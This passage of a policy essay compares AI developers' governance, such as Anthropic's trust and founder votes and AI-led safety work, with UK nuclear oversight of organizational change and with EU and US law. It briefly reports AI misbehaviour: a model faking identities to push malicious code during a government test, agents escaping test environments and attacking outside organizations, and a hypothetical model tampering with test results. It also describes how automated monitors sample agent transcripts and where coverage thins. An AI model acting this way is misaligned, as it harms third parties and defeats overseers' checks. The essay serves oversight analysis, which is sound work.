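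The founders' share lapses once its holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The first four departures would leave the founders in control, but the fifth would end their control after 90 days, and the trust would then run Anthropic, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A company that assessed each departure separately could easily miss this cumulative effect. British Energy similarly lost specialists one at a time until only one expert remained.

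Until then, Mowshowitz writes, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Employees other than the founders receive a special class of shares to vote on this and a few other matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the planned shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. Requiring the employees' agreement makes it harder for the founders to remove a check on themselves. But employees often own stock, and at OpenAI in 2023 they sided with the chief executive against the board. The requirement is therefore a better safeguard against founders who lose the staff's confidence than against a launch that nearly everyone in the company wants.

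### Who could stop a model

It is harder to establish who could stop a particular release at Anthropic. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), based on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, says the trust can stop company decisions. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. The two accounts are compatible if the trust acts through the directors it appoints. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to refer such a release to the board.

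If Anthropic's trustees learned three days before a launch that a test had gone badly, they would have to persuade or replace the directors they had appointed, and those directors would then have to overrule management. This could work in a dispute that lasts months, but it would probably be too slow for one that lasts a weekend. On paper, OpenAI's arrangement is better suited to urgent decisions, because a named committee has an explicit power to halt a release. Anthropic's has the advantage that its trustees have no financial stake, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's wealth rises and falls with the company's value.

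The expertise of those who govern an AI developer also matters, as it does when a new board takes over a nuclear site. Anthropic's filing lists AI safety among the fields of expertise its trustees are meant to have. In October 2026 the four trustees were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Trustees who mainly choose directors may not need to interpret test results themselves, but someone else in the chain of oversight must then be able to do so.

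### Duties and money

Directors of a public benefit corporation may put safety ahead of profit, but the corporate form doesn't require them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders, not people harmed by a model, can sue to enforce the balance between profit and public benefit. In a safety case, the company can claim that its directors are free to delay a profitable model. To claim that they would delay it, the company needs other evidence, such as Delaware's stricter condition on OpenAI or a record of past delays.

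A promise to stop is also less credible if the company can't afford to keep it. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. This exaggerates the burden, because revenue has been growing fast, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. But Anthropic will presumably owe most of the money whether or not a model ships on time. British Energy's fuel contracts imposed similarly fixed costs, and signing such contracts didn't change either company's organization chart.

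Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. By his reading, the company will host outside evaluators on its own initiative but will slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry does too. Investors can sue over false promises in a prospectus, so Anthropic may be willing to do more than it wrote. Even so, a safety case shouldn't assume that Anthropic would slow down alone.

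Many safety claims do not depend on a developer's board, ownership or corporate form. OpenAI's conversion to a public benefit corporation did not by itself make its models better at finding security flaws or its monitors worse at catching misuse. A claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability still holds after almost any change of ownership, provided the model stays the same. Claims about monitoring also hold until the new owner changes the budget, the staff or the staff's authority, and such changes can take months to become apparent.

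### What investors might add

A stock market listing can also make a developer easier to hold to account. In the second quarter of 2026, PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) treated it as unknown whether Anthropic's founders would have voting control and whether the trust would keep its status. The public filing in October disclosed both. A week later, Anthropic amended the filing to warn that it might soon reach a threshold in its own safety policy for AI-accelerated research. The company might have published this anyway, but securities law penalizes companies for leaving out risks that matter to investors.

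Listing also makes Delaware's public benefit duty easier to enforce. Shareholders in a private company need 2% of the shares to sue over it, but in a listed company shares worth $2 million are enough, which many pension funds could easily buy. Investors who expect an accident to destroy the value of their shares might also press for caution.

They would have little power to insist on it at Anthropic. According to the filing quoted by Lichtenberg, ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' extra votes were meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders. That insulation protects founders whether they want to delay a model for safety or release it too soon.

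Anthropic may need the protection. According to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), it is likely to spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. Investors without votes can still sell their shares, and a falling share price makes it harder to raise money and to keep employees who are paid partly in stock. On balance, a listing probably helps outsiders learn about a developer's finances and formal powers. It helps less with the details a safety case needs, such as who can delay a launch on a weekend, because investors rarely ask for them.

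### Which events should reopen the argument

A board or ownership event can usefully be tested by asking whether it changes who can stop a release, what that person may consider, or whether the company can afford to delay it. The table applies this test to events like those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Event | Reopen the safety argument? | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Sale, merger or new controlling owner | Yes, before the deal closes | Who can stop a release; budgets; promises the old owner made |
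| Conversion to a different corporate form | Yes, before it takes effect | Whether powers to halt a release survive; whom directors must serve |
| Replacement of most of the board | Yes | Whether new directors understand the risks their predecessors accepted |
| Chief executive delegates the release decision | Yes | Whether the new decision-maker also has a launch date to meet |
| Vacancy or departure that shifts control of the board or the shareholder vote | Yes | Who now has the deciding vote |
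| Stock market listing that leaves control unchanged | Short check | Spending commitments; new pressure on launch dates |
| Large new spending commitment | Short check | How long the company could delay its next model |
| New investor without votes | No, unless the contract gives it a say over products or deadlines | The contract |
| Like-for-like replacement of one director | No | Nothing beyond an ordinary handover |
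| Change of name or number of shares | No | Nothing |

Each industry has a precedent for the last row. British Energy's two subsidiaries changed their names in 1999 without needing new licences. In September 2026 Anthropic turned the trust's 1,000 special shares into one without changing the trust's power over the board.

Where the answer is yes, the developer has to recheck the safety case's claims about authority, duties and money, but does not have to repeat its tests of the model. A few people could probably do this in days if the safety case stated those claims clearly. For a merger or a conversion, this adds little to months of legal work. The developer should do it before signing, because afterward the new owner may have no reason to restore a power that the deal removed.

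An AI developer can decide in advance what happens to its releases during a crisis like OpenAI's in 2023. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates now decides whether a model is safe enough. If the board fired him again on a Friday, an interim successor might inherit a launch planned for Monday without having read the safety case. A standing rule could hold every frontier release until the new decision-maker has reviewed the evidence and the safety committee has confirmed that person's authority.

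## Anthropic and others: safety work done by AI systems and outside firms

An AI developer can hand safety work to an AI system or an outside firm without changing its board, its managers or the size of its teams. Its own staff then supervise work they used to do themselves. The UK nuclear industry puts large-scale outsourcing of a safety function in its top category of organizational change. AI developers are doing something similar, mostly with their own models, without a resignation or announcement to mark the change.

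### What an operator must be able to judge

ONR lets nuclear operators contract out work that affects safety if they remain an "intelligent customer". ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) defines this as the ability to understand where and when work is needed, specify it, set standards, supervise it, and review and accept the result. The operator remains responsible for safety regardless of who does the work.

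A licensee doesn't have to be able to do all the work itself. If contractors write a safety case, for example, the licensee's staff may lack the knowledge to do the detailed analysis, but they must be able to check its method, data and assumptions, understand its limits, and challenge it. They should also be able to take the lead in presenting the argument to the regulator.

The licensee needs a core safety capability for this, meaning the knowledge, experience and resources it keeps within its organization so that it can always control and oversee safety. ONR prefers direct employees, but it also accepts staff on loan from a parent company and "embedded" contractors, who train and work under the licensee's procedures, if the licensee can justify the balance. The company that designed a reactor never counts as part of this capability, even though it may at first know more about the plant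 than the licensee.

A licensee can lose this capability even while its contractors do good work. ONR's inspectors check for this by asking staff how they decided they needed outside expertise, how they wrote the specification, why they chose the contractor, and how they judged that the product was good enough. If staff can only refer the inspector to the contractor, the licensee is no longer an intelligent customer. The 1999 audit of British Energy, which has an appendix on the subject in the copy filed by the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, found that neither subsidiary had a policy on when to use contractors or how closely to monitor them. It also found that in some areas Scottish Nuclear could not base safety decisions on its own staff's expertise.

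ONR's definition of a contractor covers organizations and people, not AI systems, but a developer that delegates work to a model needs the same abilities, and in some ways needs them more. A contractor's managers can check its work and answer for it, whereas a model cannot take legal responsibility for anything. A company can also hire a second contractor to check the first one's work, but two copies of the same model may make the same mistake. However, a developer can test its model on thousands of tasks with known answers, which no company could do with a contractor.

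### How much of the work Claude does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company as "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves". In its October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

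Anthropic has also estimated how much of its research and development Claude leads, meaning roughly that Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. The share was 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, Claude did none of the work with full autonomy but was at least a collaborator in over 90% of it. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator graded how automated it was. Because Claude did much of this measurement itself, an intelligent customer would have people grade a sample of the same tasks and compare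 the results.

The 26% figure covers all research and development, so the share for safety work could be higher or lower. Claude has presumably taken over safety work that resembles ordinary programming, such as building test software, sooner than decisions about what a test result means.

Anthropic gives figures for two automated monitors that oversee its AI agents. The first checks actions before agents take them and blocks dangerous ones. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions Anthropic analyzed from August. The second examines completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. Software selects the roughly 50 with the highest priority for a person to review, which is about one in 2,000 of those flagged.

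### When people can no longer read it all

Suppose each flagged transcript takes ten minutes to read, as in the earlier baseline example. Reading the 50 that reach a person takes about eight hours a week. Reading all 100,000 would take nearly 17,000 hours, and Anthropic would need more than 500 reviewers. Most of the flags are probably harmless, so this would be a poor use of safety staff. But with only 50 read, a safety case could no longer depend on people reviewing suspicious behavior. It would have to depend on the software picking the right 50 transcripts, and somebody would have to check that it does.

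They could do this by reading a random sample of the rest. If they read 300 transcripts and find nothing serious, they can be 95% confident that less than about 1% are serious, but with 100,000 transcripts a week, that could still mean up to about 1,000 serious ones. To lower that limit to 100 a week, they would have to read 3,000, which would take 500 hours, or about eight weeks for two reviewers. That is feasible, but the company may have changed the model or the monitor by the time they finish.

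Code raises the same problem. Suppose an engineer in 2024 spent an hour a day reviewing code. At 45 times the volume, equally careful review would take 45 hours a day, and an engineer reviewing for eight hours would get through 18% of it. In this example, full human review becomes impossible once output grows more than eightfold. One reader discussing an essay by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation organization METR, worked out a stricter limit. If half of an engineer's time goes to tasks other than coding, and those tasks can't be sped up or skipped, even instant coding can only double output.

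Anthropic's engineers have far more than doubled their code output. They may be reading less of the code or having AI review it, or much of the extra code may need little review, which is plausible for research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) cites an Anthropic researcher who said that people try far more ideas now that they have AI's help. Before, each idea took a day or two of coding, which put them off some experiments. Code for a throwaway experiment doesn't need the same care as code that determines whether a model passes a safety test. Measuring the problem by total volume therefore exaggerates it, and a developer would do better to count the work its safety case relies on and record how much of that work a person has checked.

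### Responsibility in a team of agents

Developers also divide work among several AI agents, which can weaken checking even if each agent is competent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) investigated why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual critique did not reliably help.

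Nuclear operators would recognize both remedies, because their baselines assign each safety role to a particular post. The study did not test safety evaluations, so it is less clear how well its results apply to them. Naming an agent as safety lead also doesn't give the company a person who is accountable for the result, so the developer still needs someone to decide what the agent must check and to read its reports.

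The study suggests that splitting one agent's job among five is something like an organizational change, though few companies would record it in a change register. Switching to a new model is another. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, cites an internal Anthropic test of how well models can substitute for the company's researchers. An unreleased model scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. If Anthropic gave such a model its safety work, it would in effect replace a large part of the workforce at once. The work would probably improve, but people who had learned the old model's typical mistakes would have to learn the new one's.

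### METR's view from inside Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

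Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. As part of the evidence, scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, but other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

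Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster, which is a reasonable concern if one thinks AI development is already too fast. METR had the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know where evidence is missing.

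METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic had published its own figures for one week in July, and reasonably cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models does. An independent check would have helped show whether that week was typical.

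METR also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report, and had seen the private version. As Brinsa recounts, Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and judged that estimate more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

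The public wording left out how close and how uncertain the estimate was, although the numerical disagreement was tiny and METR did not accuse Anthropic of hiding a danger. METR had been harsher in May about the February risk report, which it did not think adequately supported its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions (METR, 2026).

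### A trigger that depends on how the company works

The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy has two conditions, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026). Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating the research, rather than more computing power or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current models.

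Unlike most thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, which concern what a model can do in a test, this one also depends on how the company does its work. That makes it the closest thing at an AI developer to a rule that organizational change triggers a safety reassessment. Because the threshold uses the word "expect", Anthropic can act before the change is complete, as nuclear operators must.

As a trigger for rechecking safety arguments, though, this threshold has two weaknesses. First, it depends on a number that nobody can measure precisely. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, so a company and its reviewers could disagree in good faith for months about whether progress has doubled. That may be tolerable if crossing the threshold has serious consequences, but if it only prompts another review of the safety case, it should be enough that the threshold has plausibly been crossed.

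The threshold also measures the speed of capabilities research rather than the state of safety work. Suppose a developer hands 80% of its safety evaluations to AI while overall progress speeds up by only 50%. The threshold would not be met, even though the people who make the safety case now do a very different job. Anthropic already grades its tasks by how much of the work AI does, so it could add a second trigger and recheck a safety claim whenever a task that supports it moves from AI-assisted to AI-led. A person would then have to record who specifies the task, who checks the result and how much of it they see.

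Faster progress also makes a review go out of date sooner. If METR is right, Anthropic would make as much progress between yearly reviews, like those ONR expects of nuclear baselines, as it used to make in about two years.

### Testing by outsiders

Government institutes and private evaluators also test developers' models and safeguards. They bring expertise the developer may lack, and they have less reason to want a launch to go ahead. But the developer still has to know whether the outside testers had the right version, realistic conditions and enough time, and what to do about the results. For example, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents, and found some. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production systems, but METR has not verified this. So OpenAI's own staff have to be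 able to tell whether the fixes work.

An outside test can also create a hazard. Bot Mutiny reports that during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had not found evidence of real-world harm. ONR expects nuclear licensees to tell contractors about the site's hazards and to agree with them on who authorizes and coordinates the work. Such an agreement is more necessary here because the institute is not Anthropic's contractor, and without one each side might assume the other was watching the model. Before the test starts, Anthropic and the institute would need to agree on which real systems the model can reach and who can stop the test.

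A developer that relies on outside testers also needs to know what it would do without them. ONR wants licensees to identify essential work that depends on a single specialized contractor, and to plan for the end of that contract. METR's study of one question at one company took about 28 person-weeks, so a developer that releases a model every two months cannot assume that a team will be free to do similar work for each release.

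Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key measurements. This could give outsiders far better evidence than a short visit. But if Anthropic came to rely on the evaluators for expertise it no longer had, they could not independently judge whether the company had enough expertise. The pool of experts is also small. According to Bot Mutiny, one member of METR's assessment team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work.

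### More capacity, or less

The case for automation is strong where people are short of time. No workforce could check a billion agent decisions in a month, so most would go unchecked without automated monitors. British Energy's safety assessors were reportedly too busy to find out why safety cases were poor, and a tool that did their routine reading could have helped. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but Cotra reached a similar figure using a different method.

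She starts from METR's finding that capabilities improve about twice as fast. Some of the improvement comes from computing power rather than better algorithms, so progress on algorithms must have sped up by more than that, perhaps two to three times. Progress on algorithms needs both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, speeding it up two to three times without more computing power takes the square of that increase in labor, or four to nine times as much. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she estimates that it takes about 10 times as much labor, with a lot of uncertainty.

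The same model gives a less encouraging result for safety teams. If AI makes safety researchers 10 times faster but they get no more computing power, their output rises by a factof the square root of 10, or about 3.2. Work that needs few experiments would gain more. As AI speeds up researchers, computing power becomes the bottleneck, so the way it is divided, which METR did not get to check, matters more.

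The case against automation is that people learn to judge work by doing it. An engineer who has run hundreds of evaluations has seen many ways for them to go wrong. If Claude runs them all, today's engineers may still judge the results well for a few years, but their successors will never have had the practice. Automation would also make it harder for the developer to respond if it lost confidence in its model. If it discovered that the model had been tampering with test results, for example, it would have to investigate without the system that does most of its safety work, and recheck everything that system had approved.

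There is no public evidence that Anthropic has lost the ability to judge Claude's work. Automation has probably increased its safety capacity wherever people can easily check the result, such as code that must pass a known test. Automation is more dangerous for decisions about which risks to test for and whether odd results matter, because a wrong answer can look as convincing as a right one. A developer has good reason to keep people practicing those decisions, even if a model could make them faster.

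A developer could measure whether its employees are keeping the skill to check safety work done by AI. Before each major release, it could plant 20 errors in AI-written evaluation reports and count how many the reviewers find. If they found 18 a year ago and find 11 now, the company is getting worse at checking its own model's work, even if no real error has got through yet. A few employees could also repeat one evaluation without AI help. If nobody at the company can still do that, its safety case depends on work it cannot check.

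## What laws and company frameworks require when a developer reorganizes

The EU's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California and New York do not mention reorganizations such as a developer dissolving its risk evaluation team. Whether the developer would have to assess the effect on safety, tell a regulator, publish anything or delay the change depends on how broadly the laws' general clauses apply and on what the company has promised in its own framework. A UK nuclear operator making a comparable change would have to assess its effect on safety first, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) could order it to stop.

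### What the EU code covers

The AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, Article 55(1) requires these companies to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The article does not specify who in the company should do this work or how many people it takes.

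The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the code is voluntary, and a company can comply with the AI Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Most of the relevant companies have signed, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not.

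A signatory must decide much of what a nuclear baseline records. Under Measure 8.1, it must define who oversees systemic risk, who manages it, who monitors that work, and who assures the board that the work is adequate. Under Measure 8.2, its management must monitor whether these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Under Appendix 3.4, evaluators need expertise in the risk they test for, such as a relevant PhD or three years' experience, and for most risks they should have at least 20 business days to test. A developer that dissolved its evaluation team would still have to meet these standards for its next model, but could do so with staff in other departments.

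Measure 8.1 also describes an arrangement that the Commission will presume to be good enough. Among other conditions, the executive who monitors risk management must not also be responsible for research or product development. OpenAI's safety teams now report to its research leaders, so unless another executive does the monitoring, OpenAI would lose this presumption and have to justify its arrangement some other way.

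Measure 1.3 comes closest to requiring a developer to assess a reorganization. A signatory must reassess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence to the framework, "has been or will be materially undermined". Examples include a material change in how the company develops models, a serious incident, and safeguards that are likely to become less effective. Reorganizations are not among the examples, but the list is open. Because the wording includes "will be", the duty can arise while a change is still being planned. Dissolving the whole evaluation team would probably require a reassessment unless successors were ready, but losing two of 11 reviewers probably would not. However, the company makes this judgment itself, and the word "materially" gives it wide discretion.

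Whether a company must tell the regulator about a reorganization depends on how its framework is worded. The framework must describe how the company allocates responsibility for risk, and the company must keep that description current. If the framework names the evaluation team and a reorganization changes that team, the company must update the framework, record why, and send the new version to the AI Office, which enforces these rules within the European Commission, within five business days of confirming it. If the framework mentions only "qualified staff", there may be nothing to update. A company can therefore reduce what it has to report by writing a vaguer framework.

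Signatories also write a report on each model that, much like a safety case, must justify why the risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.2, the report must list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If one of them occurs, Measure 7.6 calls for an update. Under the existing rules, a developer could list "fewer than nine trained reviewers" as a condition, so that a loss of staff would trigger an update. After the departures of the past three years, the loss of a safety team is surely foreseeable, and the AI Office could reasonably ask why a report leaves it out.

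Handing evaluations to an AI system comes closer to a listed trigger than dismissing the people who did them. Measure 7.6 lists a material change in how a model is used as an example, and Measure 7.1 includes overseeing or evaluating other models among those uses. But this example applies to the report on the model that takes over the evaluations, while the safety argument that needs rechecking may be the one for the model being evaluated.

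The code requires an updated report on the most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, what its setting allows it to do) have not changed. A company that lost its evaluators but did not change the model could therefore skip the update. However, the code lists the level of human oversight among "model affordances and other systemic risk sources", so the exemption might not apply if the company cut the staff who oversee the model.

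None of these measures would make the company wait, because it has to complete an assessment beforehand only if it deliberately changes a model and offers the changed version on the market. It has a reasonable time to make other updates to the report. The public might learn nothing, because Measure 10.2 requires the company to publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

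### What the Commission can enforce

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand information and access to models, require a company to reduce a risk, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and intends to use its formal powers if those are not enough.

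Under Article 2 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators working for the Commission can get the same access to a model as the developer's own employees. Under Article 5(3), the Commission can keep a model off the market even before opening formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement. It could in principle use this power against a model after a reorganization left nobody at the company to evaluate it, but it has no comparable power to stop the reorganization.

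The Commission would also have to find out about the reorganization. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who led its work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. A reorganization is easier to keep quiet than a breach, so the Commission's confidential whistleblower channel may be its best chance of hearing about one in time.

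In the first test of these powers, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October about incidents in which their AI agents escaped test environments and attacked other organizations, three of them in Anthropic's case. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

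The reported questions are about the breaches and whether they affected organizations in the EU, not about staffing. But Measure 9.2 of the code requires a report on a serious incident to include a root cause analysis, which could examine who was supposed to be watching the agents. The companies may not be accountable for the incidents under the Act at all. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers dispute how far the Act applies, partly because it exempts research. If that exemption covers internal testing, the Commission would also have less say over the staff who supervise the tests.

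### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Section 22757.12(a) requires the framework to describe the company's internal governance practices and any criteria that trigger an update. The law does not prescribe the criteria, so a company may decide whether losing its evaluators is one of them.

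A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define the term. More importantly, the requirement covers only changes to the document, so a company that dissolves a team without rewriting its framework does not have to publish anything under this clause.

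A developer may violate California law if its framework describes a team that no longer exists. Section 22757.12(e) forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company implements its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that promised evaluations by a dedicated team would therefore have to keep such a team, publicly change the promise, or risk a penalty. This is the strongest constraint California law places on a reorganization, and like the EU code, it gives companies a reason to promise less.

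Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. If a company cut the staff who oversee its internal agents, it would have to summarize any later reassessment of that risk, but it would have nothing to report if it didn't reassess.

Employees can fill part of this gap. SB 53 protects whistleblowers and requires anonymous reporting channels, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The protections cover employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluator could therefore report that the company had stopped doing tests it had promised in its framework. It is less clear whether the evaluator would still be protected after the company moved them to product work, when they might have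 the most to report.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies much of California's law, including the 30-day rule. Section 1427 sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and expressly covers a developer's failure to comply with its own framework. The Act has no section on whistleblowers.

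Unlike California, New York also requires a large developer to file a statement identifying its main owners and three contact people, under section 1428. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if a model changes owners or the information changes materially. A company that dissolved its evaluation team would therefore not have to tell the state, though it might have to if it replaced a contact person.

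The ownership rule has a gap too. A private company must name everyone who owns 5% or more, but a listed company must name only those who own at least half. Anthropic's founders hold just over half of the shareholder vote but a much smaller portion of the shares, so whether they would be named under the listed-company rule depends on whether the state counts votes as ownership.

Federal action could weaken both state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) links the New York signing to a dispute over whether federal law should override state AI laws. Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The order could not override them without Congress or a court ruling. Both states already let developers follow an equivalent federal standard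 for incident reporting, but not for other requirements, if state officials designate one.

### What the companies promise

The state laws penalize breaches of a framework and false statements about it, so a company's wording can have legal consequences. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risk, compared the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the EU code's measures on decisions, responsibilities and resources.

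Anthropic's framework gave release decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI's leaves them to the chief executive or his delegate, and Meta's leaves them to a leadership team. xAI's provides for "risk owners" responsible for particular risks. The 2026 version of Google DeepMind's framework does not specify who can block a release.

Named roles are useful because people can see when they are vacant. But most of these roles are held by people who receive the evidence, so a company could keep them all filled while losing the staff who produce it. Commitments on staffing are rarer, and DeepMind's most specific ones concern security.

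None of the five frameworks appears to treat the loss of a team as a reason to repeat an assessment. Their triggers mostly concern what a model can do. Even Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is based on the speed of progress, so dissolving an evaluation team would not trigger it. Under these frameworks, a developer could close that team the day after a release and would not break any commitment until the next model needed testing.

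The table shows the result of applying the test to each text. "Express" means the wording covers the case, and "arguable" means a reasonable reader could apply a general clause to the case.

| Text and status in December 2026 | Assess the effect? | Tell a regulator? | Publish anything? | Wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | Arguable, as part of assessing systemic risk (Article 55(1)) | None, unless the Commission asks (Article 91) | None | None |
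| EU code, for companies that signed | Arguable (Measures 1.3 and 7.6) | Express if the framework names the team (Measures 1.1, 1.3 and 1.4); otherwise arguable | Arguable (Measure 10.2) | None |
| California's SB 53, in force | None, unless the company's framework requires it | None | Arguable, if the framework has to change (section 22757.12(b)(2)) | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | None, unless the company's framework requires it | None for a team; express for a transfer of a model's ownership (section 1428) | Arguable, if the framework has to change (section 1421(2)(b)) | None |
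| Frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI (2025) and Google DeepMind (2026) | None apparent | None apparent | None apparent | None apparent |

### Hearing about it afterward

Where these rules require a company to report a change, they mostly let it report afterward. Suppose a developer decides to dissolve a team of 12 evaluators. By day 30, eight have moved to other departments and four have left the company. On day 40 the company confirms a framework that no longer mentions the team. The AI Office receives it about a week later, and by day 70 the company has published it in California with a justification. The company has met every deadline, but it didn't have to tell anyone outside for at least 40 days, and the four who left can no longer hand over their work. A UK nuclear operator planning a significant cut to a safety team would have given ONR at least 20 working days' notice before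 the cut began.

Late notice still has some value because it gives regulators and journalists something to ask about before the next release. Managers who know they must publish a justification may also think harder about the decision. But a company that writes its assessment afterward has to defend a choice it has already made, as British Energy did in its late forms.

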